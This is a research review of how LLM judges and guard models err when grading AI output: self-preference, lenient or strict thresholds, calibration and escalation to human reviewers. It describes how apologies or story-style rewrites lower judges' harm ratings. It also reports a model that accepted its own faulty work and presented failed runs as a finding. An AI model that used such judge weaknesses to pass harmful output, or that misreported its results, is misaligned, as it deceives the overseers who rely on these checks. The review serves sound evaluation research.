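| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model performed close to chance. The largest made the mistake less than half as often, but more than half of its remaining errors disappeared when the inferior answer came from another model rather than itself. In this family, more capable judges approved bad work less often overall but showed more self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, which similarly concluded that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can make it worse.

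Self-preference undermines the regression correction because the judge has a lower TNR for its own work than for other writers' work. It can also change rankings, whereas uniform leniency would not. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Excluding each judge's verdicts on its own work and that of closely related models would remove the most obvious source of the problem.

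Even the newest models produce work that needs careful checking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra accepted its own faulty work. It ran an experiment with such a low limit on output length that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. This need not involve self-preference, since a model that doesn't realise the limit caused the failures might make the same mistake when reviewing someone else's experiment.

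## Judges that decide whether an AI response is harmful

Developers also use LLM judges to measure how safe a model is. They send the model a set of requests, many of them harmful, and a judge reads each request and response and decides whether the response is harmful. The safety measure is the share of responses judged harmful.

These judges assess the response, with the request as context. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) count a clean refusal of a dangerous request as safe, and a response to an ambiguous or educational-looking request as unsafe if it supplies harmful instructions.

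When a judge misses a harmful response, the tested model looks safer than it is, and a false alarm makes it look more dangerous. With h as the true share of harmful responses, the earlier equation for approval rates becomes

reported harm rate = h × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − h) × false-alarm rate

Take a judge that is as able but lenient as the invented classifier B in the first section, with 40% misses and 2% false alarms. The table compares it with the same judge at the neutral threshold, where both error rates are about 12%:

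| True harm rate | Reported by the lenient judge | Reported at the neutral threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 19% | 35% |
| 10% | 8% | 20% |
| 1% | 3% | 13% |

The lenient judge underestimates the worst model's harm rate by about a third. But its estimate for the safest model is more than twice the true rate, because its few false alarms outnumber the harmful responses it catches. The two kinds of error cancel at a true harm rate of about 4.8%, so leniency makes a model look safer than it is only above that rate. For a model that rarely causes harm, the neutral threshold gives a much worse estimate than the lenient one.

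### Apologies and other matters of style

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. Each judge compared two responses to the same request and either chose the safer one or rated them equally safe. The 2,303 pairs came from 576 prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexual content and child sexual abuse, and three people also compared each pair.

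The judges agreed with the majority of the human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs, but every judge fell below 60% on self-harm. When the researchers repeated the judgments with the sampling temperature at zero, between 0% and 5.7% of the verdicts changed. These changes mostly cancelled out, so a model's overall win rate moved by less than one percentage point.

The researchers tested the effect of an apology by adding a sentence such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of a response. The judge compared the copy with the apology to the original. Because the harmful content was identical, the researchers counted a tie as the right answer. In the table, the net preference is the percentage of comparisons won by the copy with the apology minus the percentage won by the original. The last column comes from a more realistic test, in which the judge compared responses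 from two different models after the researchers had added the apology to all of one model's responses.

| Judge | Verdicts changed on a rerun | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in a model's win rate when it apologises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | +83 | +13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% | +76 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9% | +67 | +10 |
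| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | +66 | +6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | +48 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.1% | +46 | +4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.0% | +40 | +5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.5% | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | 0.7% | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | 1.6% | −49 | −8 |

The +97 measures how consistently GPT-4 Turbo favored the response with the apology, not how much safer it rated that response. A judge that rated it only slightly safer every time could score 100. The last column better reflects the practical effect, and 15 points is still enough to change which of two similar models looks safer.

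A preference for apologies may not count as leniency, because a judge can call one harmful response safer than another without calling either safe. A general tendency to approve also would not explain why Command R preferred the response without the apology. Most judges did not reward every sign of respectability either. They usually considered a response slightly less safe when a fake source was added, and Command R considered it much less safe.

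A more likely explanation is that judges have learned to associate apologies with refusals, which are usually safe. Suppose that an apology lowers a response's apparent harmfulness by half a standard deviation, for a judge with a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold. Among apologetic responses, the judge's miss rate rises from 16% to 31% and its false-alarm rate falls from 16% to 7%. The judge is lenient toward apologetic responses but unbiased on the rest. This bias would favor a model that apologizes and then answers anyway.

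Ordinary validation could easily miss a judge's reliance on apologies. If most of the apologies in a test set appear in real refusals, the judge will agree with people for the wrong reason. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people were not reliably less sensitive to such wording. A jury of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, reduced the effect of apologies but did not remove it.

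Style also affects judges that label one response at a time. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 responses in different styles. A person who labelled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. Yet one safety classifier, built for the HarmBench benchmark, missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories.

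The classifier's false-alarm rate also fell, from 22% to 14%. The stories therefore made it both more lenient (c rose from about −0.2 to 0.4) and less able to recognise harm (d′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.4). By the formula above, telling stories would lower a model's reported harm rate from 29% to 19% even if its true rate stayed at 10%. The test included only 50 harmful responses, so the increase in the miss rate amounts to 12 more misses.

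### Two judges, two harm rates

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) show how much a safety score can depend on the judge. They collected more than 7 million responses from 21 open-weight models and had two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, label each one as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. From these labels they calculated how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied harmfully with toxic ones.

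The Llama and Qwen judges' estimates of needless refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990 across models and benchmarks. For example, their estimates for Llama 3.1 8B on the ToxiGen benchmark were 8.61% and 8.71%. The correlation was only 0.356 for harmful compliance. The Llama judge put the same model's harmful-compliance rate at 0.11%, while the Qwen judge put it at 1.12%, about ten times as high. Al Hasan and Biswas used the more lenient Llama judge for their main results.

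The Llama judge rated 0.11% of responses harmful and the Qwen judge rated 1.12% harmful, but this gap doesn't establish that the Llama judge was too lenient. If the true rate was 1.12%, the Llama judge missed about 90% of the harmful responses. If the true rate was 0.11%, a false-alarm rate of only about 1% would explain the Qwen judge's higher figure. The Llama judge was also grading a model from its own family, so self-preference could have contributed to the gap.

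The Llama judge probably did not miss 90% of harmful responses on every benchmark. On OR-Bench, it put DeepSeek-R1-7B's harmful-compliance rate at 29.7%. A judge that detected only a tenth of harmful responses could report a rate that high only if it also labeled many harmless responses harmful. The gap between the judges probably depends on the kind of response. Al Hasan and Biswas report that the judges disagreed mostly about responses with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a cautious opening. These resemble the apologetic responses that most of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges preferred.

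One of the researchers also inspected 50 disagreements and reported agreeing with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. These counts total 88, but a person can agree with at most one of two conflicting labels, so they can't both be right if all 50 cases were real disagreements. The check therefore doesn't show which judge was more accurate.

Yang and colleagues compared more judges and had reference labels for all the responses. They collected 37,660 responses from four models to Chinese requests and tested seven automated judges on them. On requests the researchers had disguised, no judge had both the highest hit rate and the lowest false-alarm rate. This would be expected if the judges differed partly in their thresholds, though they may also have differed in ability.

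The researchers combined several models' verdicts to produce the labels, and three experts checked samples. As with Reflection's benchmark, the labels would not reveal a judge's leniency if those models shared it. Yang and colleagues count a faithful translation of harmful text as harmful in most cases, since it gives the user the same content. A judge that classifies such translations as harmless would appear lenient under this policy.

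### False alarms that inflate harm rates

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026), the largest human-labelled test in this area, mainly found that judges were too strict rather than too permissive. It used 6,642 responses from four open-weight models to harmful requests, many of which had been reworded to get past the models' safeguards. People rated each response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. A response could count as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked.

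The researchers then tested four specialised judges on a balanced subset of 2,746 responses. Average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and it varied with which model wrote the responses. The HarmBench classifier, for example, correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plainly worded requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

A badly placed threshold was not the main cause of the errors. One judge, JailJudge, had an AUC of 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama's responses, depending on how the researchers had obtained the responses. Even the highest AUC corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.5, so moving the threshold would have exchanged misses for false alarms without making the judge much more useful.

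These results probably understate how well the judges would perform in an ordinary evaluation. People labelled only responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This filter removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, and left the harder responses. The HarmBench classifier was 83% accurate on Eiras and colleagues' original responses, which were not filtered this way.

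The study could find harmless responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, but not harmful ones it had missed, because nobody labelled the responses it passed. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, but attaches the percentages to the wrong counts. The counts fit its remark that higher ratings were rarer. If they are right, 78% of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms.

False alarms accumulate when researchers try many times to obtain a harmful response and count one flagged response as a success. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a model that never produced anything harmful would still have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 attempts. One technique in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In a comparison highlighted in the paper, this technique had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each technique's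 rate by the share of its flags that were correct.

That correction removes false alarms but does not add the harmful responses that the judge missed, so a judge that makes many errors of both kinds could still make a model look safer than it is. Agreement among the judges was not a reliable guide to accuracy either, because for some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

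### Missing and unused context

Some responses are harmful only in certain circumstances. Advice to fast for two days may be acceptable for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with diabetes. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety ratings given to the same responses with and without information about the user. For highly vulnerable users, the average rating was 5 out of 7 without this information and 3 out of 7 with it. An evaluator who lacks this information will miss harm even when applying a strict threshold.

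A judge may also fail to use context it has been given. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 450 harmful-looking requests, each paired with one context in which answering would be safe and one in which it would be unsafe. The contexts include details such as who is asking and why. About 21 people judged each of the 900 request-context pairs, and the context strongly affected their answers. The models judged requests in context rather than finished responses, but a response judge faces the same difficulty.

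Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page reports that seven judges agreed with the human majority at rates from 78% (GPT-4o) to 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). These rates do not directly show how well the judges used context. If the human majority changed its answer between a request's two contexts for 40% of the requests, a judge that ignored context could still reach 80% agreement.

Sun and colleagues found notable disagreements between models and people, particularly in safe contexts, where commercial models considered an answer unsafe and people did not. These false alarms fit the idea that safety tuning makes models react to alarming requests whatever the circumstances, although the study did not test this by varying the training.

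### Judges that keep to their own policy

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ten general models and three guard models, acting as judges, can use new facts and follow unfamiliar safety policies. Most of the analysis concerns user requests, but the paper also tests judgments of responses.

The judges could use new facts. One dataset contained 194 English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, around when many of the models' training data ended. A short explanation of the slang or event raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average, and irrelevant explanations did little damage. On another dataset, with 779 prompts in four languages, explanations of regional terms brought no consistent benefit. The judges could probably already interpret most of those terms, so unchanged verdicts do not necessarily mean they failed to use the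 explanations.

The judges had more trouble following a changed policy. Under Policy A, any mention of self-harm was safe and any sexual content was unsafe. Under Policy B, even neutral information about a sensitive topic was unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their labels to follow the new policies, but they changed only about 5%. Their accuracy under the original policy was about the same with and without the policy in the prompt, which suggests they relied on a standard learned in training.

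Alloula and colleagues then replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the numbers 1 and 2 and removed any mention of safety, but kept the same rules. On the multilingual prompts, the judges changed more than twice as many labels as before. They evidently understood more of the new rules than they applied when asked about safety.

The evidence of rigidity is weaker for responses. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of harmless items passed, so guessing scores 50%. Under each new policy, the first figure is for "safe" and "unsafe" labels and the second is for numbers. SORRY-Bench, a public set of responses to harmful requests, has different categories, so its policies differed slightly.

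| Responses from | Original policy, safety labels | Policy A: safety labels / numbers | Policy B: safety labels / numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilingual dataset | 72.6% | 68.9% / 69.3% | 68.4% / 49.4% |
| Recent slang and events | 65.7% | 66.8% / 69.0% | 62.1% / 69.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 78.2% | 80.2% / 82.7% | 73.2% / 76.9% |

With safety labels, a new policy lowered accuracy on responses by at most 5 points and raised it in two cases. On the multilingual requests alone, the new policies lowered accuracy by 10 and 13 points. Numeric labels usually improved accuracy slightly on responses, but under Policy B they reduced it to chance on the multilingual dataset. So changing the label words does not reliably make a judge follow a policy.

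A judge that applies its own standard regardless of the policy will seem lenient when the policy is stricter than that standard and strict when it is looser. It misses neutral mentions of sensitive topics under Policy B, while under Policy A it misses some sexual content and raises false alarms about self-harm.

One test gave judges a deliberately absurd policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges followed it, even when this meant passing seriously harmful requests. But the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, still flagged between 15% and 45% of the harmful requests that were safe under the policy. An operator might welcome these false alarms, since the requests were dangerous. They are a defect only if the operator needs the judge to apply a policy that differs from the developer's.

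### Direction of error and the missing base models

How a study selects its items strongly affects whether it finds misses or false alarms. Rewriting known harmful responses or withholding facts about a vulnerable user gives a judge new chances to miss harm. Labelling only flagged responses, or placing alarming requests in innocent settings, mostly exposes false alarms. Comparing two responses can show which one a judge prefers, and comparing two judges can show which is stricter, but neither comparison shows whether a judge is too lenient. These studies therefore do not support a general claim that safety judges are permissive.

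None of these studies compares a tuned judge with its base model. CASE-Bench comes closest, because two of its judges share the same pretraining: Meta's Llama 3 70B assistant and an independent version called Dolphin. Meta's version agreed with people on 86% of items and Dolphin on 80%. The difference suggests that later training affects safety judgments, but agreement rates don't show whether Dolphin made more misses or more false alarms. Alloula and colleagues included GPT-OSS-20B and a guard model trained from it, but GPT-OSS-20B was already an assistant.

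The before-and-after test by Azmat and colleagues is still the most relevant evidence on what causes the permissive bias, because its models also labelled chatbot responses. However, its prompts changed along with the models.

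## Changing the balance of errors: thresholds, prompts and further training

A developer who finds a classifier too lenient can lower its threshold, change its prompt, train it further or send some of its decisions to people. The resulting change in errors also helps to diagnose the problem. If a small adjustment removes most of the misses and adds few false alarms, the model could already recognise the faults and its threshold was too high. If each extra fault caught brings many false alarms, the model cannot distinguish faulty cases from acceptable ones.

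### A threshold based on costs

Let q be the probability that an item is harmful. The expected cost of flagging it is (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm, and the expected cost of passing it is q times the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for the probability of "unsafe" is 0.5. An operator who takes the likelier of "safe" and "unsafe" is implicitly assuming that the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09.

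This rule needs calibrated probabilities. Take the overconfident model described earlier, whose log-odds were five times too large. If a comment has a 20% chance of being harmful, that model outputs about 0.1%, so an operator with a threshold of 0.09 would pass it. The operator would have to lower the threshold to about 0.00001 to apply the rule correctly.

The calibration also has to match the share of harmful posts on the platform. Suppose a model is calibrated on a test set where half the posts are harmful, then deployed where 1% are. If the harmful and harmless posts each resemble those in the test set, a post that the model scores at 50% has a 1% chance of being harmful.

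To compare whole classifiers, an operator can calculate the expected cost per item:

R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the prevalence and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. The table applies the formula to two moderators with the average error rates of OLMo-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B on Safety-Flag. The lenient one has a false-alarm rate of 9.8% and a miss rate of 54.1%, and the stricter one has rates of 27.2% and 7.5%. The last column shows the cost of flagging nothing.

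| Prevalence π | Relative cost of a miss λ | Lenient moderator | Stricter moderator | No flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 10 | 2.75 | 0.51 | 5.00 |

At 1% prevalence, flagging nothing is best until a miss is about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. The lenient moderator is best from there up to about 37 times, and the stricter one is best above that. At 50% prevalence, the stricter moderator is best even if a miss is only half as bad as a false alarm.

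Under the equal-spread assumption, the cheapest criterion is

c = ln[(1 − π) / (πλ)] / d′

At 1% prevalence, the best c is positive whenever a miss is less than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so some leniency is right for a very wide range of weightings. The stricter moderator has a d′ of about 2.0. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, its best c would be about 1.1, where it would miss 54% of harmful posts and wrongly flag 1.6% of the others. The lenient moderator also misses 54% but raises six times as many false alarms, so its main defect in this setting is poor discrimination, not its high miss rate.

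### Calibrating guard models

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The average calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 14% to 29% on user prompts and from 11% to 28% on chatbot responses. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their predictions confidence scores above 90%. When nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, a modest change in threshold alters few labels.

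The researchers tried three fixes that need no retraining. For one of them, temperature scaling, they fitted the constant on XSTest and used it everywhere else. This reduced Llama Guard's average error on responses from 22.7% to 19.4%, but increased that of another guard, MD-Judge, from 11.4% to 14.5%. Temperature scaling doesn't change any labels at a threshold of 0.5, so it can't correct leniency by itself.

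Contextual calibration can change labels. It treats the probabilities a guard gives for a blank input as bias and divides later probabilities by them. WildGuard correctly rated a blank prompt 99.5% likely to be safe, but the method treated that rating as bias, so after the correction the guard would flag any prompt with a P(unsafe) above 0.005. Its calibration error fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, where every request is harmful, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which also contains harmless text. This is what would happen if the guard began flagging almost everything.

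Contextual calibration still reduced the average error of the other five guards on user prompts. One of them, the defensive version of Aegis, rated the blank prompt only 29% likely to be safe, so the correction raised its threshold for flagging a prompt as unsafe to about 0.71, making it more lenient.

The third method, batch calibration, adjusts for the guard's average prediction over a batch of items. It works badly if most of the batch is harmful, because it corrects for a high flagging rate even when that rate is right. With batch calibration, Llama Guard 3's error on HarmBench rose from 8.8% to 23.3%.

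Recalibration can't fix errors that come from using the wrong evidence. Liu and colleagues asked Llama Guard 3 to classify blank responses. The average probability of "safe" was 63% after a safe request and 16% after an unsafe one. A blank response cannot be harmful, so the guard was apparently still classifying the request.

### Thresholds on new data

In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another, using seven chat models that accept images. They set thresholds that allowed at most 5% false alarms on training data from the first dataset. On the second dataset, the average false-alarm rate exceeded 5% for every scoring method they tried, including the calibrated ones.

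The classifiers were therefore stricter than intended on the new data. A change in the mix of items can cause this, as it did across the Bluesky samples.

The prompt's wording is another source of instability. Weng and colleagues reworded each model's prompt in 15 ways that kept the task and labels the same. For a typical item, P(unsafe) had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the wordings, depending on the model and dataset. With variation this large, an operator who edits a prompt should choose the threshold again.

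Averaging scores across several prompt wordings helps most when the new data differ from the calibration data. On the first dataset, the best single prompt after calibration had an average calibration error of 4.2%, compared with 4.9% for the calibrated average of all 15. On the second, the error was 13.3% for the single prompt and 9.7% for the average. Averaging all 15 takes 15 queries per item, but without calibration, three prompts typically gave 60% of the benefit.

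### Strict instructions, policies and examples

A prompt can shift the threshold even when the operator cannot see the model's probabilities. Gupta and Tanwisuth ran the closest controlled test of instructions to be strict, comparing system prompts, but they measured refusals, not labels. For labels, the nearest equivalent is Pham and colleagues' warning about unusual names. The warning raised recall, but the test gave the models little chance to make false alarms.

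A more direct test would run the same moderation prompt with and without "if in doubt, flag it" and compare the rates of misses and false alarms. If misses fell sharply and false alarms barely rose, the model had been failing to flag faults that it could detect.

The effect of a written policy is harder to interpret because the policy changes both what counts as a fault and how readily the model flags one. Worked examples can do the same. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced Bluesky's policy with examples, Gemma 4's c on random posts fell from about 0.7 to 0.1, and its d′ rose from about 2.3 to 3.1. The false-alarm rate with the examples was about 5%. If only the threshold had moved, the same drop in misses would have raised it to about 18%. The examples seem to have clarified the policy and made the model less reluctant to flag posts, although the sample contained few unsafe posts.

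Rewording a policy usually affects the strength of a model's bias more than its direction. Weng and colleagues report that a paraphrase in Hu's study changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points but preserved the direction of error in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Swapping the answer letters reversed the direction more often. Operators may therefore want to check whether a model simply favors one of the answers before they rewrite a policy to make the model stricter.

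### How a guard model is made

In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) describe how IBM turned its Granite 3.0 language models into guards. They first paired 7,000 user prompts with responses from three language models, and three people independently labelled each pair. They trained an early guard on these labels and ran it on new examples. People then labelled 1,000 of the examples on which the guard was least certain. The researchers added synthetic data for risks such as attempts to get around safeguards, and used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to answer "Yes" for a risk and "No" otherwise.

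The early guard had called only 409 of about 11,000 responses unsafe, but 400 of the 1,000 examples selected for the second round of labelling came from that group. If models learn how common each label is, this selection should make the finished guard's threshold stricter. But choosing examples the early guard was uncertain about leaves out harm that it confidently missed, so the new labels would do less to correct those errors.

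Guard models usually start from general language models. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) traces Llama Guard to Llama 2, WildGuard to Mistral 7B and ShieldGemma to Gemma, while Aegis started from Llama Guard. A developer can often choose between a base model and its assistant-tuned version. If assistant tuning causes leniency, a guard that starts from an assistant might inherit some of it. To test this, researchers would need to give both versions the same guard training and compare c for the resulting guards.

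*CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of safety in AI companions, trained three models on the same data with the same settings. Accuracy after training was 73.5% for Llama Guard 3, 68.3% for the chat model Qwen3-8B and 67.0% for Qwen3Guard, so earlier safety training gave no consistent advantage. None of the three was a base model, and accuracy does not show which errors changed.

### What further training changes

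Two small classifiers trained from base models became too strict. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder, which reads a whole text at once, and a decoder, which generates text as chat models do. Each had 400 million parameters and was trained on about 29,000 labelled user prompts from Aegis 2.0. The researchers compared them with Ministral 3 8B, an assistant about 20 times larger that was given only instructions.

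The table shows results on a different dataset, OR-Bench, made up of harmless prompts that look harmful and a smaller set of toxic prompts. The values of d′ and c follow from the published rates. Both decoder rows report results from the same method of updating the weights.

| Classifier | False alarms | Misses | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder trained to give a verdict | 66% | 18% | 0.5 | −0.7 |
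| Decoder trained to give a verdict, then a reason | 29% | 12% | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Encoder trained to give a verdict | 27% | 7% | 2.1 | −0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B, prompted | 3% | 5% | 3.6 | 0.2 |

The small classifiers were never tuned as assistants, so assistant tuning cannot explain their errors. Their training labels might explain part of their strictness, since 59% of the training prompts were unsafe. But according to the formula for the most accurate threshold, that share should produce a c of only about −0.2.

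Adding a reason to the training examples made the decoder much better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The model wrote its reason after the verdict, so the reason could not influence the decision in use and must have helped during training. Adding a sentence of the same length with no useful content did not improve accuracy on Aegis.

On Aegis, every trained model did better than Ministral's written verdicts, so a test limited to familiar data would have favoured the small classifiers. On the other safety datasets, Alderete and colleagues also found that the versions with a separate classification layer ranked prompts less accurately than Ministral. Moving these classifiers' thresholds would therefore not close the gap.

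Accuracy alone can hide leniency after training too. In *SecureBreak*, Arazzi, Kembu and Nocera (2026) fine-tuned three models on labelled chatbot responses, 60.5% of which were safe. Accuracy rose from 57–63% to 76–83%. If the test set had the same mix, a model that called everything safe would have scored 60.5%, about the same as the models before training. With that mix, a model with 83% accuracy could miss anywhere from none to about 42% of the unsafe responses.

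Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter assistant version of Qwen3 on about 650,000 examples from 36 English hate-speech datasets. Its average score on 17 tasks, mostly macro F1, rose from 50 to 70. When they withheld the tested dataset's training data, the average reached only 56. About 70% of the gain therefore depended on training on the same dataset, perhaps because datasets differ in their definitions and label frequencies.

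The task of deciding whether an offensive post targets anyone gives some support to the idea that models learn label frequencies. In HASOC's training data, 85% of offensive posts targeted someone, and in another dataset 88% did. Training lowered the HASOC score from 63 to 53, or to 44 without HASOC's own training data. If the test set had the same mix as the training data, a model that always answered "targeted" would score about 46. Edman and colleagues also suggest that differences in annotation rules could be responsible.

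Training on English data made the model worse at classifying text in other languages. It still classified non-hateful test sentences almost perfectly, so its errors were mainly missed hate speech, especially in Arabic and Hindi and for slurs. Lowering the threshold would do little to catch slurs the model does not recognize, although missing them looks like leniency.

Developers can also train a filter for a specific policy. In *PAM*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn each rule into test prompts and to write responses that followed or broke it. They needed models without safety restrictions to write the violating responses, because ordinary assistants often refused. A panel of LLM judges scored every response from 1 to 5 for compliance, and they trained a 2-billion-parameter filter to predict the scores.

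The filter returns a score for each rule, so the operator can set a separate threshold for each. Fatehkia and colleagues also balanced the training data across score levels, which should prevent bias caused by uneven labels. But the filter would inherit any leniency the judges shared. On four sets of human-scored responses, the filter's agreement with the human scorers was 0.62, close to the 0.63 agreement among the scorers themselves. The main error measure, the average distance from the human score, does not show whether the filter scored violations too leniently.

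OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads the policy each time and reasons about whether the content breaks it. An operator can then change the policy without retraining, but the PAM filter ran 5 to 100 times faster than models of this kind. In Reflection's tests, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard leaned toward leniency, so reading the policy does not guarantee a neutral threshold.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

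In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied when a moderation system should escalate a decision to a human reviewer. The model could answer "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" (for example, if a transcript was missing) or "inconclusive definition" (for example, if the policy had a gap). A second, simpler model used these answers, the label probabilities and the first model's stated confidence to predict whether that model's decision was right.

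The researchers compared this predictor with simpler rules, such as escalating items when the model's most likely answer had a low probability. On text, that rule sent 339 of GPT-4o mini's roughly 900 decisions to reviewers at a reported cost of $138, more than the $127 cost of never escalating. The predictor sent 148, at a reported cost of $38.

The cost formula exaggerates the savings because it counts the benefit of each error a reviewer catches twice, first by removing the error from those that got through and then by subtracting its cost. The F1 scores imply that about 105 of the predictor's 148 escalated decisions were wrong. If each caught error counts once, the total cost is about $118, a saving of only 7%, and the cost of the simpler rule rises to about $210.

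The saving was small because of the assumed prices. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so escalation was worthwhile only if at least 64% of the escalated decisions were wrong. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, the break-even point would be 10%. Misses and false alarms had the same price, so the results do not show how well escalation works for an operator who mainly wants to avoid misses.

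Escalation also cannot catch errors in decisions that the system rates as likely to be correct. In the video test, each model had 45 wrong decisions among about 300. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the simple probability rule escalated seven decisions, so it missed at least 38 errors. The learned predictor escalated 15 and missed at least 30.

A permissive model is likely to have this problem because uncertainty is highest near its own threshold, and some of the harmful items it passes are well below that threshold. Classifier B from the first section, for example, misses 20 of 50 faults. If people reviewed everything within half a unit of its threshold, they would see about 71 of the 1,000 items and recover about nine of the misses, while the other 11 would pass without review.

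Asking several models and escalating the items they disagree on helps only if they make different mistakes. Jain and colleagues' fourteen judges, for example, shared many of their misses. Random checks of passed items can reveal these shared misses, but they are inefficient when harm is rare. With classifier B's error rates and a prevalence of 1%, reviewers would find about four harmful posts in every 1,000 passed posts they checked. That could give a rough estimate of the miss rate but would catch very few of the misses.
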